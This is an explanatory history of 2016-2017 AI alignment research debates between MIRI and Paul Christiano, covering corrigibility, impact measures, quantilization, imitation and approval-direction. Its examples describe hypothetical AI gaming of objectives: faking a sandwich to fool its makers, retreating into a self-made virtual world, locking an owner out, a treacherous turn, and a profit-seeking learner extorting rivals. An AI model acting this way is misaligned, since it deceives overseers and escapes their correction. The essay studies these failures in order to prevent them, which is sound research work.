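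The agenda draws most clearly on Christiano here, since he supplied the type of agent, the objection to it and a remedy. But Taylor and her co-authors left out internal approval-direction, his safeguard against an agent that searches for actions its overseer would overrate. They discussed tools for showing an overseer a system's reasons, which would help with such a proposal, but did not consider training the reasoning itself on the overseer's approval.

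### A sandwich, a cat and a house

The remaining five problems concern machines that pursue goals with less human involvement.

*Environmental goals* are goals about the world itself. In the 2014 agenda, the puzzle was how an agent could find "diamond" in its own model of physics. In Yudkowsky's example, one person shows objects to an AI's camera, and another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The AI may learn to value the button presses and then look for ways to get them without strawberries.

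Taylor and colleagues sketched a solution for a machine that has to put a sandwich in a room. People first put a real sandwich there, and the machine records the resulting state of its world-model as G. It then scores any other state S by its closeness to G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

The function φ reduces a very detailed state to a short list of numbers, and choosing φ is the hard part. Suppose the machine fools its makers with a printed picture of a sandwich and a rock of the right weight. The readings match those of a real sandwich, but if the machine moved its camera, it would see that the sandwich was paper. A φ based on what the machine would observe after various actions can therefore distinguish the two states.

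This fails if the machine connects its sensors to a virtual world that it has programmed to look right whatever it does. Taylor and her co-authors suggested requiring φ to change slowly. Just before it enters the virtual world, the machine could still look around and find no sandwich, so φ should place that moment far from a state with a real sandwich. To use illustrative figures, if that distance is 10 and a single step can change φ by at most 1, then φ places the virtual world at least 9 away from the state with the real sandwich. They presented the idea as worth exploring and had no proof that it would work.

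*Conservative concepts* came from Yudkowsky's burrito example, which Taylor's May post still used but which had been replaced by screwdrivers by July. If a machine has seen 10,000 screwdrivers, people want it to make a fairly average one, even if a tiny one is cheaper. To distinguish this from ambiguity identification, MIRI described a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty. A robot that identifies ambiguities would ask whether cats are food, while a conservative robot would assume that they are not.

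Christiano had objected to this line of work in the comments on Yudkowsky's list. He argued that a conservative machine would still be at a significant disadvantage against one without such limits, and he thought it more natural to try first to make imitation effective. He was also "hopeless" about getting a machine to extend the idea of a burrito correctly on its own.

Christiano thought a learner could become cautious without special design. Someone, probably Yudkowsky, questioned this in a reply. The writer argued that if the training data label fresh burritos as good and stale ones as bad, the machine may remove every trace of staleness and keep going in that direction, far beyond any normal burrito. Or it may learn how people judge burritos and make a strange object that leaves them absolutely certain it is one. The writer conceded that a machine with enough hypotheses might avoid both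 mistakes, but suggested that building in caution directly could be easier for systems only slightly more capable than people. MIRI followed this view, not Christiano's, when it made conservatism a separate research problem.

*Impact measures* had appeared in the 2014 agenda under the name "domesticity". One method penalises the difference between how the world would be if the machine carried out its plan and how it would be if the machine did nothing. Taylor and colleagues applied this to a machine that builds somebody a house. Living there may affect the owner's career and the local economy, so the machine could reduce its measured impact by locking the owner out. They suggested exempting effects caused by the finished house, but this would also exempt the house's collapse if the design was unsound. The machine would still need to ask people about some effects.

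*Mild optimisation* is meant to stop a machine from trying too hard. A machine may still try too hard when it only has to meet a target. If people ask for at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% confidence, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which meets the target. In 2015, Taylor proposed a different rule that she called *quantilization*, in which the machine ranks its possible actions by their chance of success and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%.

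If the machine picks from 10,000 of a million actions, each of those 10,000 is 100 times as likely as it would be if the machine picked from all million. The expected harm from any danger that nobody has thought of is therefore at most 100 times that of a random action. This is useful only if random actions are very safe and about one in 100 is good enough for the task. Taylor and her co-authors acknowledged that it is difficult to define a range of actions that meets both conditions.

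*Averting instrumental incentives* extends MIRI's work on corrigibility from the shutdown button to all the intermediate aims that are useful for almost any goal. Taylor and her co-authors still knew of no satisfactory way to let people change a machine's objective. They also considered a machine that knows it is flawed, as in Arbital's hard problem of corrigibility.

The agenda did not discuss Christiano's argument that an approval-directed agent would accept correction because its overseer wanted it to, although it cited the essay in which he made that argument.

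### No amplification

Taylor and colleagues did not mention amplification, whether under that name, as bootstrapping or as part of ALBA. This is partly because Christiano published his most detailed posts on the subject in October 2016. But he had explained the basic idea in December 2014, and his comments on Yudkowsky's list named bootstrapping as a way to make imitation effective.

The omission matters because the MIRI researchers raised the difficulty that amplification was supposed to overcome. They doubted that imitation would extend to tasks such as designing a new type of jet engine or answering a topologist's mathematical questions. To imitate an engineer, a machine might need a detailed psychological model of that engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering.

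Without amplification, a machine that imitates people or seeks their approval can do little that people could not do or judge themselves, and MIRI described both approaches as limited in this way. It presented imitation as giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI in exchange for milder failures, and expected that nobody could implement strict imitation efficiently. Christiano, by contrast, wanted aligned systems to be nearly as efficient as unaligned ones.

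Taylor and her co-authors did not say why they left amplification out. They may have thought it unsuitable for an agenda aimed at machine-learning researchers, since Christiano himself wrote that autumn that the problem was better suited to philosophers.

### The other agenda of 2016

Christiano's ideas also reached machine-learning researchers by a more direct route. He was one of the six authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a project led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain. MIRI matched four of its five problems to problems in the new agenda, though it described some of the matches as very rough:

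- Avoiding negative side effects corresponds to impact measures.
- Avoiding reward hacking, in which a system interferes with the source of its reward, corresponds to environmental goals.
- Scalable oversight corresponds to informed oversight.
- Robustness to distributional change, meaning good behaviour in situations unlike those in training, corresponds to ambiguity identification.

Safe exploration, which concerns systems that learn by trying things out, had no counterpart.

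*Concrete Problems*, by Amodei, Christiano and others, emphasised experiments on practical problems in modern systems. Taylor and colleagues wrote that they spent less time on existing research that others could build on, and more on new directions. MIRI placed its new agenda between *Concrete Problems*, which starts with the long-term problems most applicable to current systems, and agent foundations, which starts with the least understood ones.

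Christiano was a common source for both agendas, so their overlap doesn't show that two groups independently reached similar conclusions. Taylor and her co-authors wrote that conversations with him had inspired some of their topics. They also took robust human imitation from him, which has no match in MIRI's comparison with *Concrete Problems*.

### Adoption or selection?

One could argue that MIRI had adopted Christiano's programme, since half the team was to work on an agenda that credited him with many of its initial ideas, treated imitation and approval as plausible objectives, and cited six of his posts. Taylor and colleagues also took from one of those posts the general requirement that solutions still work for much more capable machines. They cited Christiano's warning that otherwise a gap would open between what people could do safely with machine learning and what they could do efficiently.

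The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that MIRI selected particular problems from Christiano's work and studied them alongside its own. Christiano hoped that a learner trained on an overseer's judgments would learn caution, low impact and deference together. Taylor and her co-authors treated each of these as a separate problem. MIRI hoped that several such safeguards would justify more confidence in a machine than any one alone, and that if some proved impossible, the others would still help. This is closer to Yudkowsky's approach than to Christiano's.

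MIRI also kept a very demanding standard of proof. Taylor and her co-authors wanted guarantees that "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", so they considered *conformal prediction* inadequate for their purposes. This statistical method gives a set of possible answers and can guarantee, under certain assumptions, that the set contains the right one about 95% of the time. Over a million decisions, it would still miss the right answer about 50,000 times, and they thought even one error could be highly undesirable.

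KWIK learning can meet their standard, but only if one of its hypotheses is correct. A variant that partly relaxes this condition may need exponentially more answers from people as the number of features in the problem grows. Taylor and her co-authors applied the same standard to the problems that came from Christiano and asked for a statistical guarantee that an imitator would eventually give reliably good answers.

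Christiano was willing to accept ordinary errors as long as they were not malignant, and he hoped for well-supported assumptions instead of a formal proof. How much this differs from MIRI's standard depends on what counts as a "significant" mistake. If only catastrophes count, both sides wanted much the same result and disagreed mainly about the evidence they would need before trusting a system to achieve it.

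MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) placed most research on the agenda under error tolerance or value specification. MIRI rated its 2016 progress at 1 out of 5 on error tolerance and 2 out of 5 on value specification, and predicted 1 for both in 2017. Taylor wrote in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* that she had stopped working on the agenda's problems, and MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that she and LaVictoire had left.

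## Should researchers align existing learners or first understand reasoning?

MIRI planned to divide its time equally between machine learning and agent foundations, without settling which was more likely to make AI safe. Christiano wanted researchers to work out how to align the kinds of learning systems that already existed. Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein thought that people first had to understand how an ideal agent would reason. Jessica Taylor published an account of this disagreement in January 2017, after many conversations with all four.

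### Messy and principled AI

Taylor called an AI "messy" if developers find it by brute-force search or by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's settings step by step to reduce its errors. A "principled" AI would follow from a theory of reasoning similar to Bayesian probability theory, which specifies how evidence should change an agent's beliefs. Christiano hoped people could align messy AI. The three MIRI researchers doubted it, though they would accept messy components inside a principled system if developers severely restricted what those components could do.

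Taylor thought people would agree more easily on how compelling an intuition was than on which research programme to follow. So she listed 18 intuitions, four of which both sides shared. Soares confirmed that the six she gave for MIRI resembled some of his own main reasons.

| Held by | Intuitions |
| --- | --- |
| Both sides | Orthogonality, instrumental convergence, edge instantiation and patch resistance |
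| MIRI | Finding the mental procedure behind a confusion can dissolve it; people who skip this step only hide the confusion; mainstream AI research mostly skips it; applying it to intelligence would let people design agents they expect to be aligned; without it, any claim that an AI is aligned is suspect; simple rules of reasoning work even where nobody can check the answers |
| Christiano | Technical problems nearly always have either a solution or a good reason why there is none; researchers should look for both; they should try to align whatever techniques work best; people's narrow preferences are a more hopeful target than their ultimate values; foreseeable technology deserves priority; robust learning needs little human oversight; AI assistance makes that oversight far more powerful; good reasoning may be inherently messy |

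### Confusion in a box

Developers who train a neural network to predict the answers to mathematical questions may get good predictions, but they will know no more than before about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved. On MIRI's view, they are still confused, but now about what the network learns to do.

Taylor used the minimax algorithm to show what understanding reasoning would add. A program that plays a game by minimax picks the move that leaves it best off if its opponent always makes the best reply. Someone could in principle have discovered this rule by noticing how people think when they play. Anyone who knows the rule can explain the program's moves, because an idealised human player would make them for the same reason. MIRI hoped for a similar account of intelligence in general. The designers of an AI assistant could then imagine how they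 would think if they were assisting aliens, and build a machine that approximates that thinking.

Without such an account, MIRI's researchers found it hard to imagine what could justify confidence in an AI. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded MIRI, published a document in 2016 in which a MIRI researcher called robust abstract reasoning a crucial part of alignment and doubted that humanity could achieve it "without principled understanding".

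Minimax is a favourable example because a game has fixed rules and an agreed winner. Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be more like biology, which has some large-scale principles, such as evolution, but its details have no simple description. He saw the poor record of hand-written reasoning compared with learned reasoning as evidence for this.

In a related complaint, a LessWrong commenter said that MIRI and LessWrong had started with the full problem, assuming unlimited computing power, and hoped to find an approximation later. Machine-learning researchers had instead started with small problems, such as recognising handwritten digits, and scaled up the methods that worked until they could classify photographs. The commenter searched for AIXI, a mathematical model of an idealised agent, and found 634 results on LessWrong but only one on Reddit's machine-learning forum.

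These counts show how far apart the two communities were, but not which had the better method. Another participant replied that MIRI worked from the top down because it wanted theoretical guarantees for situations far outside an AI's training. This participant doubted that anyone could prove such guarantees for a program even as complex as a modern video game, and worried that MIRI's approach might be too slow to matter, but still thought it was probably the safest.

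### Solutions and obstructions

In Christiano's research experience, a technical problem usually has either a solution or a clear reason why nobody can solve it. Taylor gave an example from statistics. A model that predicts Y from X can have good guarantees if new data resemble its training data. If the new data are recognisably different, two models that agree on all the training data may disagree completely on the new cases, and researchers can't tell from the training data which is right. Given this fundamental obstruction, they should stop looking for the original guarantee and ask what extra assumptions they need.

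Christiano wanted to approach alignment the same way, alternating between proposing solutions and looking for reasons they must fail. Taylor thought this partly explained why Christiano's research looked so optimistic, because he kept pursuing the most ambitious goal until he found such a reason. The statistical example also shows why MIRI was worried, since an AI that becomes more capable than people will probably face situations very unlike its training.

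His most ambitious goal was a way to turn *any* AI technique into an equally powerful aligned one. Safety researchers are a small fraction of all AI researchers, so they are unlikely to invent the most effective techniques themselves. If an unaligned system works because gradient descent finds settings that score well on a measure of competence, they should look for an aligned system that works for the same reason, with a measure that covers alignment too.

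He also saw no clear argument that the problems MIRI studied were parts of the problem he cared about, since an AI that respects people's narrow, everyday preferences might leave questions such as decision theory to those people. Taylor found this intuition important and expected it to hold, but she thought MIRI distrusted it because it was vague. The old confusions might return when somebody tried to make it precise. She considered testing it with simple models of agents that have narrow values but no proper utility function, and would not have been surprised to find them very hard to formalise.

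### Why start with existing techniques?

In March 2016, Christiano pointed out that nobody knew how to align even existing reinforcement learners. He thought researchers should do their best to solve this problem, even if they expected new techniques to replace current ones. They could then study whatever difficulties each new technique added.

That November, he developed the argument in an essay on "prosaic" AGI, meaning general AI that developers build without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. To show the danger, he imagined a reinforcement learner running a company to maximise its profit. The learner might make cheaper products, but it might also extort rivals and influence governments. Shareholders would benefit only as long as they kept effective control of the learner's hardware and reward.

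He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, a modest figure, but he had other reasons for giving the case priority. One was that researchers would gain little by waiting to learn which design would be built. Suppose four designs are equally likely and each needs its own method of alignment. Researchers who knew which design to expect could work at most four times as fast, because those who did not know could divide their effort among all four. In general, if p is the probability of the most likely design, the speed-up is at most 1/p.

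The choice also depended on when AI would arrive. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as it would be if AI arrived later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem before an early arrival. If, for illustration, the chance of AI within 15 years were one in four, those early scenarios would account for about 77% of the work's expected value. They were also the scenarios in which AI was most likely to resemble existing systems.

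In the March comment, Christiano also summarised what he took to be Yudkowsky's opposing view. In that view, future techniques would bring new kinds of difficulty, and researchers should concentrate on these because they would probably be the most serious. Systems like those of 2016 were probably very hard or impossible to align, and building an aligned AI would first require inventing new AI techniques. Working on alignment for existing techniques was therefore especially futile.

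Christiano thought it was worth trying to align prosaic AGI even if Yudkowsky was right about this. Proving that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible approach, and nobody had come close to doing this for prosaic AGI. If researchers tried and found a clear reason for failure, they would have strong evidence that the world needed to coordinate to avoid building such systems. This is a good reason to try, provided that failure produces a clear reason and not just disappointing results.

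Developers built today's most capable AI models largely by training big neural networks, which supports Christiano's choice of systems to study, but AI development since then has not shown that anyone can align them.

### Where Taylor saw agreement

Taylor thought the two sides were converging on the question of how an AI could learn to reason well about things nobody can check. She defined a *learning problem* as a task whose answer people could score with less than about two weeks of work. Many important questions, such as what effects a policy will have over a century, are not learning problems. Yet people have found fairly simple rules of reasoning that work beyond the cases they can test. For instance, scientists make predictions about distant galaxies, which they can observe only indirectly.

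Developers might find such rules by brute force, searching for a short program that does well on many games and other testable tasks, then using that program for very different work in the real world. Taylor expected the result to be unaligned, because the search might find a program controlled by simulated beings with aims of their own, as in the argument about Solomonoff induction. To compete, an aligned AI would have to acquire equally good rules in a safer way.

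According to Taylor, Christiano mostly agreed and favoured studying this problem in the style of agent foundations, though not through MIRI's existing agenda. She imagined that theorists might discover a safe procedure for finding good rules, but that the procedure would need far too much computing power to run, and something like ALBA could then turn it into a practical system. She admitted her picture of this was vague and that she did not quite understand Christiano's own approach to the question.

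She remained somewhat optimistic about his larger plan and pessimistic about the alternatives. Her main doubt was that finding one good AI system might be far easier than finding a way to align every system anybody could build. She thought this was a reason to pursue other approaches in parallel.

One commenter questioned the contrast between messy and principled AI. The commenter thought the important question was whether researchers could define an aligned AI mathematically and prove that a particular algorithm met this definition, or at least support the claim with a precise and well-tested conjecture. Taylor agreed that the contrast now looked like a false dichotomy. She guessed that the main disagreement was whether safety researchers should make aligned versions of other people's algorithms or design their own.

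Christiano thought some systems could be trusted without a mathematical theory. If people had reason to expect a machine to be intelligent only so far as it imitated an intelligent person, he thought an informal argument might be enough to rule out a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. A commenter objected that such a machine would be no more capable than a human. Christiano had already conceded that nobody yet knew how to build one, let alone one that could compete with the best reinforcement learners.

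Taylor's list did not settle the matter. Many of Paul Christiano's disagreements with MIRI were still messy and imprecise when AI Impacts later interviewed him for *Conversation with Paul Christiano*.

### A more pessimistic view

Wei Dai doubted both programmes. In a 2016 discussion of what else MIRI might try, he wrote that Christiano's approach was the only other one he knew of that was "somewhat developed". He was skeptical of it, but added that he might be too skeptical about everything. He thought MIRI was betting on the slim chance that its unusual approach to AI would prove much easier than the mainstream one, and he was not sure that Christiano's approach had a better chance of success.

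In reply to Taylor's account, Dai said he was more pessimistic than either side in two respects. The first was how much help people need to discover what they really value. MIRI thought they needed a lot, but that providing it was a solvable problem. Christiano had once imagined letting a person reflect in a fairly benign simulation, but in his newer plans, as Dai saw them, people had to judge messages from possibly hostile superintelligences under time pressure. The second was philosophical progress, which Dai thought nobody understood. Where people cannot check their ideas by experiment or proof, as in politics and religion, their views tend to drift apart. He expected that turning even a promising theory of philosophy into something an AI could use would take decades.

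A later reply, probably by Soares, urged developers not to have their first superhuman AI work out humanity's ideal values. It argued that they should instead build the least powerful system that could stabilise the world, then use the time this gave them to think. Dai accepted that this might bring him much closer to MIRI's view on the point.

Taylor suggested a test case in which an AI puts some people in a secure box with food and housing, gains as much power as it can, and asks them after 100 years what to do next. Dai objected that rivals would attack the box, perhaps by sending its occupants a manipulative message. Christiano thought the occupants needed only to make some progress towards becoming wiser without losing their values, and that even one person thinking for a day would do. But Dai thought the occupants would have to leave their enormous power unused until they knew how to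 use it safely, and would eventually have to solve every important philosophical problem.

Dai also feared that AIs would gain so much by merging that any AI unable to agree on terms would lose. Christiano proposed a simple bargain in which two equally powerful parties build one agent to secure resources and later flip a coin for control of them. Dai replied that this suits only some parties. Suppose there are 100 units of resources and the loser keeps one. A party that values every unit equally would be as happy with the coin flip as with a guaranteed 50 units, but one whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources would be as happy with a guaranteed 10 or so (√(99 × 1)). Christiano answered that a party willing to gamble could keep making risky bets until it had either lost everything or become strong enough to win a war, so the cautious party was never guaranteed half the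 resources.

Christiano also argued that such problems would not greatly reduce the value of alignment research. Suppose that good enough worldwide coordination would protect people from dangerous AI and from later hazards, including philosophical mistakes. Let P₁ be the chance of achieving it before dangerous AI arrives, and P₂ the chance of achieving it before the next hazard. If there is no later hazard, solving alignment helps whenever coordination comes too late for AI, which has probability 1 − P₁. If there is one, solving alignment helps only if coordination comes after dangerous AI but before the next hazard, which has probability P₂ − P₁. If P₁ were 20% and P₂ were 60%, for example, the chance that solving alignment helps would fall from 80% to 40%. Christiano thought that the benefit would fall by no more than half.

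Dai considered this far too hopeful and rejected the comparison with other hazards. He argued that nearly every AI would want to prevent a technology that could destroy everything. But if aligned AIs had to wait for slow humans to settle a philosophical question, unaligned AIs would gain by moving ahead and have no reason to agree to wait.

### What would alignment cost?

Dai was also more pessimistic about how aligned AI would compare with unaligned AI. He thought an AI that had to serve complex human values would be harder to design, maintain and defend than one that made paperclips. MIRI hoped to build something better than unaligned AI, and Christiano hoped to match it, but Dai thought even matching it was unlikely.

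Christiano expected alignment to add to the cost of an AI project, but he hoped this extra cost would grow more slowly than the cost of the project itself. If it grew with the square root of the project's cost, for example, alignment would add 10% to a project costing 100 units and 1% to one costing 10,000. He thought it quite possible that the extra cost would instead remain a fixed share of the project's cost, and he had seen no strong argument either way.

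Dai doubted that researchers would find a fundamental obstruction to alignment, even if it took too much time and effort. He thought an efficient aligned AI almost certainly could exist, so nobody could prove it impossible, but people would find it slower and harder to build for many messy reasons. Christiano was looking for something narrower, a recipe for aligning the products of a particular research programme. If he could show that one programme had no such recipe, he thought he could persuade people to treat it with care. Dai pointed out that two techniques might each have a recipe while their combination had none. Christiano planned to solve the first, then the second, then the combination, concentrating on those that developers seemed likely to use.

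He had already found one possible obstacle. He explained that the growing pessimism Dai had noticed in his blog comments concerned algorithms that build a model of a person and then search for whatever the model rates best, such as the best translation of a sentence. He admitted that this case might make his most ambitious goal impossible.

In another LessWrong exchange, Dai asked whether act-based agents could survive competition with fully autonomous ones. He agreed that act-based agents needed fewer answers to philosophical questions in advance, but he expected their dependence on people to become a serious weakness in some area, perhaps warfare or self-improvement. He preferred an AI that could correct its philosophical errors by itself, as people sometimes do, though he thought this was also unlikely to succeed.

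Christiano expected imitating agents to be at a disadvantage, but saw no reason why approval-directed agents should be. Developers might be able to collect people's judgments in advance, and if they couldn't, oversight might add less than 1% to costs. He acknowledged that even this would matter eventually. If oversight made an aligned economy grow 1% more slowly than its rival, the aligned economy would still be 93% as large after the rival had doubled ten times, but only half as large after 100 doublings. Christiano thought a superintelligent civilisation could take its time dealing with such a slow problem. This is reasonable if the cost is about 1%, but Dai worried that one decisive weakness could end the competition much sooner.

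### A funder's assessment

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of than to pursue highly reliable agent design, the core of agent foundations. He took the training idea largely from Christiano. He gave agent design about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if the research reached maturity. He knew of no case in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix a real AI system, and few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. If researchers turned out to need deeper theory, he expected some earlier and less dangerous failure to reveal this.

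Dewey still wanted MIRI's work to continue at roughly its current scale, partly because few others would do it and because he respected the people who disagreed with him. Soares replied that basic theory had been useful before, as with Bayesian methods in machine learning. He also said that a serious design flaw would most likely produce an AI that did not work or was obviously misaligned, and that developers might then be unable to fix it in time.

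Although Christiano preferred to work with existing learners, he wrote in his essay on prosaic AGI that he felt "pessimistic about human prospects" in a world where nobody knew how to make such learners carry out human wishes and they became more powerful than their owners and the law.
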